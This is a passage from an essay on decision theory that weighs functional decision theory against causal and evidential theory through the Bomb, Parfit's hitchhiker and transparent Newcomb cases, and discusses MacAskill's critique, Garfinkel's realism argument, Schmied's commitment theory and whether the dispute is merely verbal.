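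The reply also fails if the predictor doesn't run a simulation. A commenter on the August 2025 post supposes that the predictor analyses the agent's brain instead. The agent then has no particular reason to suspect being a simulation, but it seems that FDT still recommends Left, because the prediction still depends on the agent's decision function. One could answer that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person would itself be conscious, but that is a strong claim to rely on when the predictor only has to get one choice right. Stuart Armstrong, who rejects most of MacAskill's objections, thinks that the agent should take Left if the agent may be a simulation, but Right if there was no simulation and the agent knows the prediction.

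### What paying the driver commits an agent to

Armstrong also points out that Parfit's hitchhiker violates Guaranteed Payoffs when she pays the driver, since she already knows she is safe. Anyone who thinks she should pay must therefore reject the principle as MacAskill formulates it, or at least allow exceptions.

Another reader gives the everyday example of someone who wants her silence to reveal nothing when she has committed a crime. She must also stay silent when she is innocent, even though she would then do better to say she is innocent, because if she always spoke up when innocent, people would treat her silence as a confession. But a causal decision theorist can recommend silence to an innocent person who expects to be questioned again, because it protects her later. The example counts against Guaranteed Payoffs only if nobody will ever question her again, which is not an everyday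 situation.

Evidential decision theorists also accept Guaranteed Payoffs, so the same reader isn't quite right to object that it assumes CDT. But the principle does assume that an agent should choose by what she knows at the time of choosing, which CDT and EDT accept and FDT rejects. MacAskill therefore can't use it as a neutral premise against FDT.

He could, however, defend a narrower principle: an agent who is certain of the payoffs should not choose the worse act when being disposed to choose it has brought her no benefit. The hitchhiker may then pay, since she is alive only because the driver expected her to. The agent in Bomb should take Right. She should also take Right by Gauthier's 1994 test, because a resolution to take Left would now leave her worse off than if she had never made it.

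The June 2026 essay gives another example, which works differently from Bomb. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates the agent and wakes her only if he predicts that, thirty years after waking, she will cut off her own leg for no benefit. He is right 99.9% of the time. FDT recommends that she cut off her leg if losing it would be less than about 99.9% as bad for her as never waking. The essay calls this crazy, since she is already awake.

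Demski couldn't call this agent unlucky, because almost everyone who would cut off her own leg wakes up and has to do it. But like the hitchhiker, she has already received the benefit of her disposition. FDT's defenders can say that she is giving up a leg in exchange for thirty years of life and whatever comes after.

| Case | How often a follower of FDT faces the costly choice | What her disposition has already brought her | What the choice costs her |
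|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | 99% | Her life | $1,000 |
| Transparent problem, both boxes full | 99% | A full box B | $1,000 |
| The sleeper, thirty years after waking | 99.9% | Being awake | A leg |
| Mechanical Blackmail, after the letter | Less than 0.1% | Nothing | $999,000 more than paying |
| Bomb, on seeing the bomb | One in a trillion trillion | Nothing | Her life, which $100 would save |

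*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory*, a July 2026 post, tries to make Left easier to accept by treating it as loyalty to a commitment. It invites readers to make a "great commitment" now to do, from then on, whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. It imagines a person who has made this commitment and now sees the bomb. She works through the odds in tears and reaches for the Right box, but finds that she can't betray her past self and takes Left. The post allows that choosing Left may be irrational as a decision, and that whether a real person could go through with it is an empirical question.

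This makes the choice psychologically believable. But a causal agent who committed only after the prediction would make her usual exception for predictions already made, and so would take Right. The post answers that nobody has yet predicted real people accurately enough for the exception to matter. That is true of its readers, but in Bomb the predictor was almost perfectly accurate, and the agent may have committed after the predictor died.

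Bomb raises the same question of principle as Mechanical Blackmail. Someone who thinks the blackmailer's victim should refuse has only two new reasons to take Right in Bomb, the greater loss and the smaller saving. But for a reader drawn to FDT by the hitchhiker case, Bomb is strong evidence against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula recommends dying for a benefit the agent never received, and nothing in the hitchhiker case supports that.

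## What the two sides mean by "rational"

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, as in Bomb, the two sides agree about what each kind of agent earns on average and what each choice is worth once the agent can see the boxes. They still call opposite choices rational. This may be because they use the word "rational" in different ways, as several people on both sides have suggested.

### Four questions about two full boxes

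"Rational" could refer to at least four things in this dispute:

- the act that the agent's reasons best support at the moment she chooses
- the act that comes from the most successful way of deciding
- the way of deciding that a designer should build into an agent
- the way of deciding that an agent would keep after thinking it over

Suppose an agent sees $1,000 in box A and $1,000,000 in box B, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Causal and evidential theorists say her reasons support taking both boxes, because she is choosing between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000. Functional theorists say her reasons support taking only box B, because the prediction depended on what her decision function returns in exactly this situation.

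Which act comes from the most successful way of deciding depends on when we start counting people's winnings. People who would leave box A do far better on average if we start when the predictor examines them, but those who take both boxes do $1,000 better if we start only once they see that both are full. A causal theorist can count from the examination, accept that leaving box A comes from the more successful method, and still deny that the agent has any reason to do it.

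Followers of all three theories agree that a designer who wants her agent to make money should build one that takes only box B, if she finishes it before the predictor examines it. They disagree only if the predictor has already finished her work, as they did about an agent who rewrites herself after the scan.

What an agent would keep on reflection depends on the theory she already follows. A functional agent looking at the full boxes is content with a method that tells her to leave box A. A causal agent in the same position may decide to change how she deals with later predictors, but she sees nothing to gain by changing how she deals with this one. Both descriptions can be true because they are about different agents, but neither helps someone who hasn't yet chosen a theory.

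| Question | Causal theorist | Evidential theorist | Functional theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which act do her reasons support now? | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Take only box B |
| Which act comes from the most successful way of deciding, counting from the predictor's examination? | Take only box B | Take only box B | Take only box B |
| What should a designer build before the examination? | An agent that takes only box B | An agent that takes only box B | An agent that takes only box B |
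| Which choice would the theory's own follower endorse, with the full boxes in view? | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Take only box B |

Functional and causal decision theory contradict each other only about what the agent's reasons support. One can consistently hold that the agent should take both boxes and that her designer should have made her unable to do so. If functional decision theory were only a claim about successful methods or good designs, most causal theorists could accept its verdict here and keep their own theory.

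### A standard for acts and a method for reaching them

MacAskill suspects that FDT is mostly a claim of that kind. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he uses a distinction from moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness, the standard for which acts are right, and a decision procedure, the method people actually use to decide. His example is chess, where the standard for winning is checkmating the opponent's king. A player who thought only about checkmate would play badly, and she would do better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. But the rules of thumb don't determine who wins, and a player who follows them all still loses if she is checkmated.

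Utilitarianism similarly sets a standard, by which the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. People may do better by that standard if they follow simpler rules, such as almost never lying. MacAskill points out that some people would do worse by it after learning it, perhaps because others would start to feel used by them. Someone who had never heard of the standard could still meet it in every decision.

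Causal and evidential theorists offer their theories as standards for judging acts, and don't require anyone to use them to deliberate. Yudkowsky and Soares most often ask a question about procedures: which theory would bring an agent the most utility over her life if she used it to make decisions? MacAskill concludes that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT, and he finds it odd that a whole paper compares them as rivals. Sylvester Kollin made a related complaint in the title of a 2022 post, *FDT is not directly comparable to CDT and EDT*.

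In *Realism and Rationality*, Ben Garfinkel (2019) explains why it matters whether a decision theory is an algorithm or a claim about what people should do. We can say how well an algorithm performs once we have chosen a precise measure, but he thinks it makes no sense to ask how well a claim about what people should do performs. In his example, the predictor is perfect, and the agent can have brain surgery beforehand that commits her to one-boxing. CDT recommends the surgery because it will cause the predictor to fill box B. After the surgery, CDT recommends taking both boxes, but she no longer can. Declining the surgery is also a mistake under CDT, so every course of action open to her includes a choice that CDT rejects. An algorithm would have to carry out one of these courses, and we could then count its winnings. CDT, understood as a standard, only identifies the mistake in each course.

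Garfinkel adds that a causal theorist would also apply her standard to the act of programming. Garfinkel is confident that, if asked which algorithm to install in an AI system that will face many such predictors and can't modify itself, she wouldn't choose one that always follows CDT.

FDT's defenders can answer that their theory also tells an agent what to do now. Yudkowsky and Soares describe it in their abstract as a "normative principle for action" that tells agents to treat their decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would be best. Levinstein and Soares also say explicitly that FDT is about which acts to perform. Even the hostile June 2026 essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* describes all three theories as answers to the question of which act to take.

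MacAskill anticipates part of this answer. We can judge acts directly, by their consequences, or indirectly, by whether they conform to something else that we judge by its consequences. In the philosopher Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, for example, we judge sets of rules directly and acts indirectly. MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are probably offering an indirect account, in which an act is right if it conforms to the best decision procedure.

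But a theory that judges acts indirectly still gives verdicts on which acts are right. When breaking a promise would do slightly more good than keeping it, a utilitarian may say that breaking it is right, and a follower of Hooker may disagree. Their verdicts conflict even though one of them is reached by way of rules. In the same way, the agent in front of two full boxes should leave the $1,000 according to FDT, but take it according to CDT. MacAskill's charge would be fair only if FDT gave no verdict on what she should do at that moment.

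A commenter on his critique shows how to state the theory as a standard for acts without supposing that a mathematical function had a different output. On this version, CDT recommends an agent to build for the problem, and the right act is whatever that agent would do. Building a one-boxer before the predictor arrives causes both the later choice and the prediction, so CDT recommends building one, which makes one-boxing right. When nobody is predicting the agent, CDT recommends building an agent that responds to whatever it learns.

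This is a clear standard for acts. But it agrees with FDT only if we imagine building the agent before anyone makes a relevant prediction, and the commenter would need to explain why we should always imagine building it that early.

MacAskill's distinction damages the argument for FDT more than the theory itself. If players who protect their queens win more games, that is evidence about how to play, not a reason to change the definition of checkmate. Likewise, if one-boxers get rich, that is evidence about how to decide. It supports a standard for acts only when combined with something like the bridging principle, which Gauthier defended and Parfit rejected. MacAskill also remarks that nobody could carry out FDT's calculations from moment to moment. That would make FDT hopeless as a method for human beings, which suggests that its defenders should present it as a standard.

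### Whether there are facts about what one should do

So far, both sides have assumed that some standard for acts is the correct one. Garfinkel asks whether FDT's defenders are entitled to assume this. Realism is, roughly, the view that there are facts about what people should do or believe, and anti-realists deny that there are any. Garfinkel noticed that members of the rationalist community, the online circle in which FDT developed, often call themselves anti-realists, while the papers on FDT argue that CDT and EDT are incorrect and that another theory is correct. If anti-realism is true, no decision theory is correct.

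Garfinkel finds the same tension in Yudkowsky's early writing on Newcomb's problem. As he reads it, we can ask whether people who take one box end up richer, but there is no further question about whether taking one box is "reasonable". Academic decision theorists, however, are trying to answer that further question. Garfinkel says that an anti-realist who joins their debate is a bit like an atheist who eagerly follows arguments about which god is the true one.

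Yudkowsky could reply that by "rational" he means whatever wins. Garfinkel doubts that this definition identifies a particular choice. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $1 and has one chance in a billion of paying 1,000,000,001 "win points", where a dollar is worth one point. Buying it has an expected gain of 10⁻⁹ × 1,000,000,001 − 1, or a billionth of a point. A person who maximises expected winnings therefore buys the ticket, but she almost certainly ends up with less than someone who refuses it.

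The usual axioms of expected utility don't settle the matter either, because they require only that an agent maximise the expected value of some function. A cautious person could maximise the expected square root of her points. If she has one point to spend, keeping it is worth √1 = 1 to her, and buying the ticket is worth 10⁻⁹ × √1,000,000,001, or about 0.00003. She refuses the ticket, and she is as consistent as someone who buys it. Wei Dai agreed with Garfinkel that "tends to win" isn't well defined. He noted that the biggest winner may have been lucky, and that if a strategy succeeds in some possible histories and fails in others, someone has to decide how much weight to give each history. He thought the right weights might be a fact about what is reasonable.

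Garfinkel takes another argument from Parfit. A devil offers a man who cares only about pleasure and pain a year of certain torture in return for a lollipop and a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure. The torture and the chance of pleasure cancel out exactly in expectation, so the lollipop gives the offer positive expected value. An adviser who thinks it is right to maximise expected value says that the man should accept, while one who thinks it is right to avoid such risks says that he should refuse. They seem to be having a real argument, but if "should" just meant "would maximise expected value", the first adviser would be stating an empty truth and the second an obvious falsehood.

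Likewise, neither side can win the argument about the boxes by defining "rational". If the word meant "best by FDT's formula", it would be trivially true that leaving the $1,000 is rational, and no causal theorist would deny it. It would be just as trivial that taking both boxes is rational if the word meant "best by the causal formula".

Two readers of Garfinkel's post thought that anti-realists could go on using such words without difficulty. One, ESRogs, compares "should" to "north". Most people treat the direction a compass points and the direction of the pole on which the earth turns as the same. In Greenland the two differ, and a traveller has to say which one she means, but the word is still useful. On this view, someone who says what people should do is making several claims about consequences and also expressing her own attitude, which does no harm until these diverge. The transparent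 problem would then be a case where "rational" needs the same clarification, because the most successful method no longer leads to the act with the best effects.

Richard Ngo says that much advice is factual. "If you want to get to the bakery, take a left turn" means much the same as "The convenient way to the bakery is to the left." Similarly, "If you want to be rich after meeting predictors, be a one-boxer" may just describe what happens to one-boxers.

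Garfinkel answers with an example in which Alice says that eating meat is the most effective way to get protein, so people who want protein should eat meat. Bob agrees that it is the most effective way but says that people shouldn't eat meat, however much they want protein. If Alice takes Bob to be disagreeing with her advice, the advice must mean more than the claim about effectiveness, which he accepts. Ngo thinks the example shows only that Alice assumed her listeners had ordinary goals and that Bob wants to change which goals count as ordinary.

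Ngo's explanation is plausible for Alice and Bob but harder to apply to the full boxes. The causal theorist accepts that people who would leave box A are usually richer, but denies that the agent should leave it. She and the functional theorist have stipulated the same goal, money for the agent. If they still disagree about what the agent should do, neither the facts about winnings nor a difference in goals explains why.

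Garfinkel says that he reasons as though there were facts about what one should do, but he doesn't claim to have shown that there are, and he knows of no good answer to an argument by the philosopher Sharon Street. She argues that natural selection didn't favor accuracy when it shaped our intuitions about what to do, so it would be a strange coincidence if they matched any independent facts. If Street is right, the intuition that a blackmailer's victim should pay is as doubtful as the intuition that the hitchhiker should. Another post, *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, concludes that there is no well-defined fact about which decision theory is better.

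Anti-realism favors neither side, because it would remove both the claim that FDT is correct and the claim that CDT is. The two sides would still share a body of facts. Garfinkel notes that supporters of CDT and EDT agree about how any given agent will behave, what effects installing a given algorithm will have, and how much money each agent will tend to make. He concludes that settling which theory is correct would do little to make AI systems safe, since what a design will do is a question of fact. He put the chance that such work would help avert large-scale accidents at under 10%, and was somewhat more hopeful about comparing algorithms directly.

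### Keeping faith with a past self

Elias Schmied suggests that FDT's defenders could keep nearly all their advice if they stopped calling it decision theory. His July 2026 post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory*, leaves the question of which choices are rational to decision theory. In his example, the person facing the bomb has made a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. A new subject, commitment theory, would study that commitment. He describes it as the study of how exactly we should force our future selves to be irrational.

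In Schmied's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, the passenger reaches the cash machine and wishes she could keep her $1,000. She thinks paying is obviously irrational but can't imagine walking away, because ever since committing to pay she has been the kind of person who pays. Schmied thinks of this as loyalty to one's past self and doesn't find it mysterious. People tell themselves at night to get up early, and in the morning they do it because they decided to, although they would rather stay in bed.

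Schmied hopes his proposal will end a deadlock. He quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who attributes much of the academics' lack of interest in FDT to a "semantic disagreement" about what decision theory is for. Under the proposal, a causal theorist could still say that it is irrational to pay the driver, leave the $1,000 or refuse the blackmailer. She would only have to agree that it is good to become someone who does these things, which she mostly accepts already.

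MacAskill's Global CDT is a similar compromise, but Schmied prefers his own commitment theory because it relies on a single idea, whereas Global CDT evaluates characters, rules and motives one by one. He also thinks commitment theory covers a version of counterfactual mugging in which the result of the "coin" was fixed from the start, so that heads was never really possible. An agent who judges dispositions by what she now knows sees no benefit in being disposed to pay after tails, but if she committed herself before she knew the result, she still has a commitment to keep.

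The proposal leaves open what the commitment covers. One reader wondered whether he had committed himself to demanding $9 in every $10 ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to divide the money and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A commitment to demand $9 earns $9 if the other player gives in, but nothing if she has already committed to refusing anything below $5. We can't say what it would have been good to commit to without knowing what others have committed to, and when. Schmied expects later research to fill in such details. Until then, calling the great commitment good by definition tells people very little about what they have agreed to do.

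Wei Dai objected to giving up the word "rational". He said that Schmied was asking FDT's defenders to stop arguing over what it means, and that winning this argument mattered more to him than making their advice easier to accept. He admitted he was confused about what the word implies, but he regards rationality as a central part of what people should do. He saw no sense in conceding that we should make our future selves irrational before ruling out a more elegant notion of rationality, on which we should always do what is rational.

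Schmied answered that he was proposing a way to start conversations, and that people who accepted the smaller claim could then discuss the deeper ones. He also suggested that rationality might have two sides, one about choices and the other about commitments. Dai replied that more people might accept the theory in the short run, but that the concept would become more fragmented and confused, which he thought was a bad tradeoff.

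Dai is right that the compromise has a drawback. On Schmied's proposal, a person can know that an act is irrational and also that she ought to have made herself unable to avoid it. She then needs to know what to do if she finds that she can avoid it after all. A single notion of rationality would settle this. Its elegance is a reason to look for one, but doesn't show that leaving the $1,000 would count as rational under it. Causal theorists have a single notion too. They say the rational thing is to make the commitment when it will help, and to break it later if one can and nothing further depends on keeping it.

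The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who has published academic papers on FDT, also commented on the proposal. He thinks CDT and FDT are both right because they answer different questions, CDT about which act is rational and FDT about which decision algorithm is rational. In his view, Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm doesn't always produce the rational act, although we naturally expect it to. He compares this to the conflict between judging acts by their consequences and judging rules by theirs.

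Yudkowsky answered that this misdescribes FDT, which treats the agent's algorithm as fixed and compares the outputs it might give, rather than comparing algorithms the agent might have had. An agent facing two full boxes gives an output by choosing. If FDT ranks her outputs, it ranks what she is about to do, and Easwaran can't treat it as answering a separate question about algorithms without changing the theory.

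Although Schmied proposed the compromise, he doesn't believe that the dispute is only about a word. He disagreed with Easwaran too, and said that FDT's supporters make a much stranger claim than Easwaran allows, namely that the correct *act* is the one that looks irrational from where the agent stands. He thinks they are right but haven't properly explained why. In a footnote to his post, he says that commitment theory isn't the account he prefers and that it ultimately fails, because nobody can say what is rational without doing some metaphysics, for instance about whether other possible histories are real.

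### Leaving the word out

A commenter on MacAskill's critique thought much of the argument resembled the old puzzle about whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody is there to hear it. Once we know that the air vibrates and that nobody hears anything, there is nothing left to find out. The philosopher David Chalmers gives a test for such disputes in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). We bar both sides from using the suspect word and see whether they still disagree about any part of the original dispute. If they don't, they were probably arguing only about the word.

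Suppose, then, that nobody may say "rational". The causal theorist now says that the agent should take both boxes, and the functional theorist says that she should take only box B. They still disagree, but perhaps "should" is just the old word in another form. If we forbid "should", "reason", "mistake" and "correct" as well, the two sides can agree on a long list of statements:

- Box B contains $1,000,000, and nothing the agent does will remove it.
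- If she picks up both boxes, she will leave with $1,001,000.
- People who would take both boxes on seeing them full rarely get to see them full.
- If the predictor had expected her to take both, box B would be empty.

A causal theorist may still doubt that it makes sense to suppose a mathematical function had a different output. This disagreement is real but secondary here, because the predictor examined the agent herself. Both sides can describe what would have followed if she had been a different sort of person, and they agree on everything in the list above.

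The two sides would act differently. A causal theorist who has made no commitments would take both full boxes, while a functional theorist who follows her theory would leave the one containing $1,000. Both want as much money as they can get and know what is in the boxes, but each thinks the other is about to do the wrong thing.

Asking what people would advise is a better test than asking what they would hope for. MacAskill said that if he knew what a long-dead predictor's boxes contained and his child did not, he would hope that she followed CDT. A commenter replied that he would want his own child to follow FDT even then. They may have had different things in mind, such as the money in this one box or how the child would fare in the rest of her life. If a friend who is unlikely ever to meet another predictor phones with the boxes in front of him and asks what to do now, the adviser has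 to answer that one question.

The answer depends on whether the predictor foresaw the call. Suppose the friend always does what his adviser tells him, and the predictor knew this and modelled the adviser too. The causal adviser tells him to take both boxes, because the million is already there and taking both gets him another $1,000. The functional adviser tells him to leave box A, because the predictor was trying to work out what she would say, and people whose advisers say "take both" usually find box B empty.

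Suppose that the call is a surprise. The predictor considered only what the friend would do by himself, and filled box B because he would have left the $1,000. The prediction did not depend on the advice or on what he would do after hearing it. By FDT's own formula, the functional adviser should tell him to take both boxes, as the causal adviser does. The two advisers disagree only when the prediction depends on the choice they are advising him about. This is the disagreement that Yudkowsky and Soares originally described, and it remains when neither side uses the word "rational".

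Chalmers's test doesn't show whether the disagreement is about a fact. He allows that some concepts may be so basic that no other words can express them, and he treats "ought" as a candidate. If it is one, two people could run out of other vocabulary and still disagree about a fact. A realist of the kind Garfinkel describes would say that the two advisers disagree in this way and that one of them is mistaken. An anti-realist would say that they favour different ways of acting and that there is no further fact for either to get wrong. On both views the friend has received incompatible advice, so he can't decide between them by learning that his advisers use a word differently.

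Other parts of the dispute are largely verbal. A causal theorist may say that the hitchhiker has a rational disposition but performs an irrational act, while someone else calls the act rational and means only that it comes from the most successful way of deciding. They give her the same advice in the desert, and if both would also tell her to keep her money in the city, they differ only over how to use the word "rational". MacAskill's distinction helps identify such cases.

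Schmied's committed person and a follower of FDT are harder to tell apart. Both leave the $1,000 behind, although the committed person calls this irrational and the FDT follower calls it rational. They would also give a friend the same advice if the commitment covers advice that predictors foresee. The two views differ if an agent has made no commitment and first hears of the predictor when the full boxes are in front of her. Under FDT she should leave box A, but under commitment theory she has no promise to her past self to keep.

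She could still make the great commitment on the spot. By the causal calculation, including the boxes in front of her would cost her $1,000, while including future games would gain her $979,010 if another predictor later offered her the same one. If she had to include both or neither, the commitment would be worth making as long as she thought the chance of a second game was more than about 0.1%. But if she can choose the terms, she will exclude the prediction already made, as causal agents usually do. Commitment theory therefore can't replace FDT for the agent in the original problem. To persuade her to leave the $1,000, its supporters would have to argue that leaving it is the right choice even for someone who never promised to.
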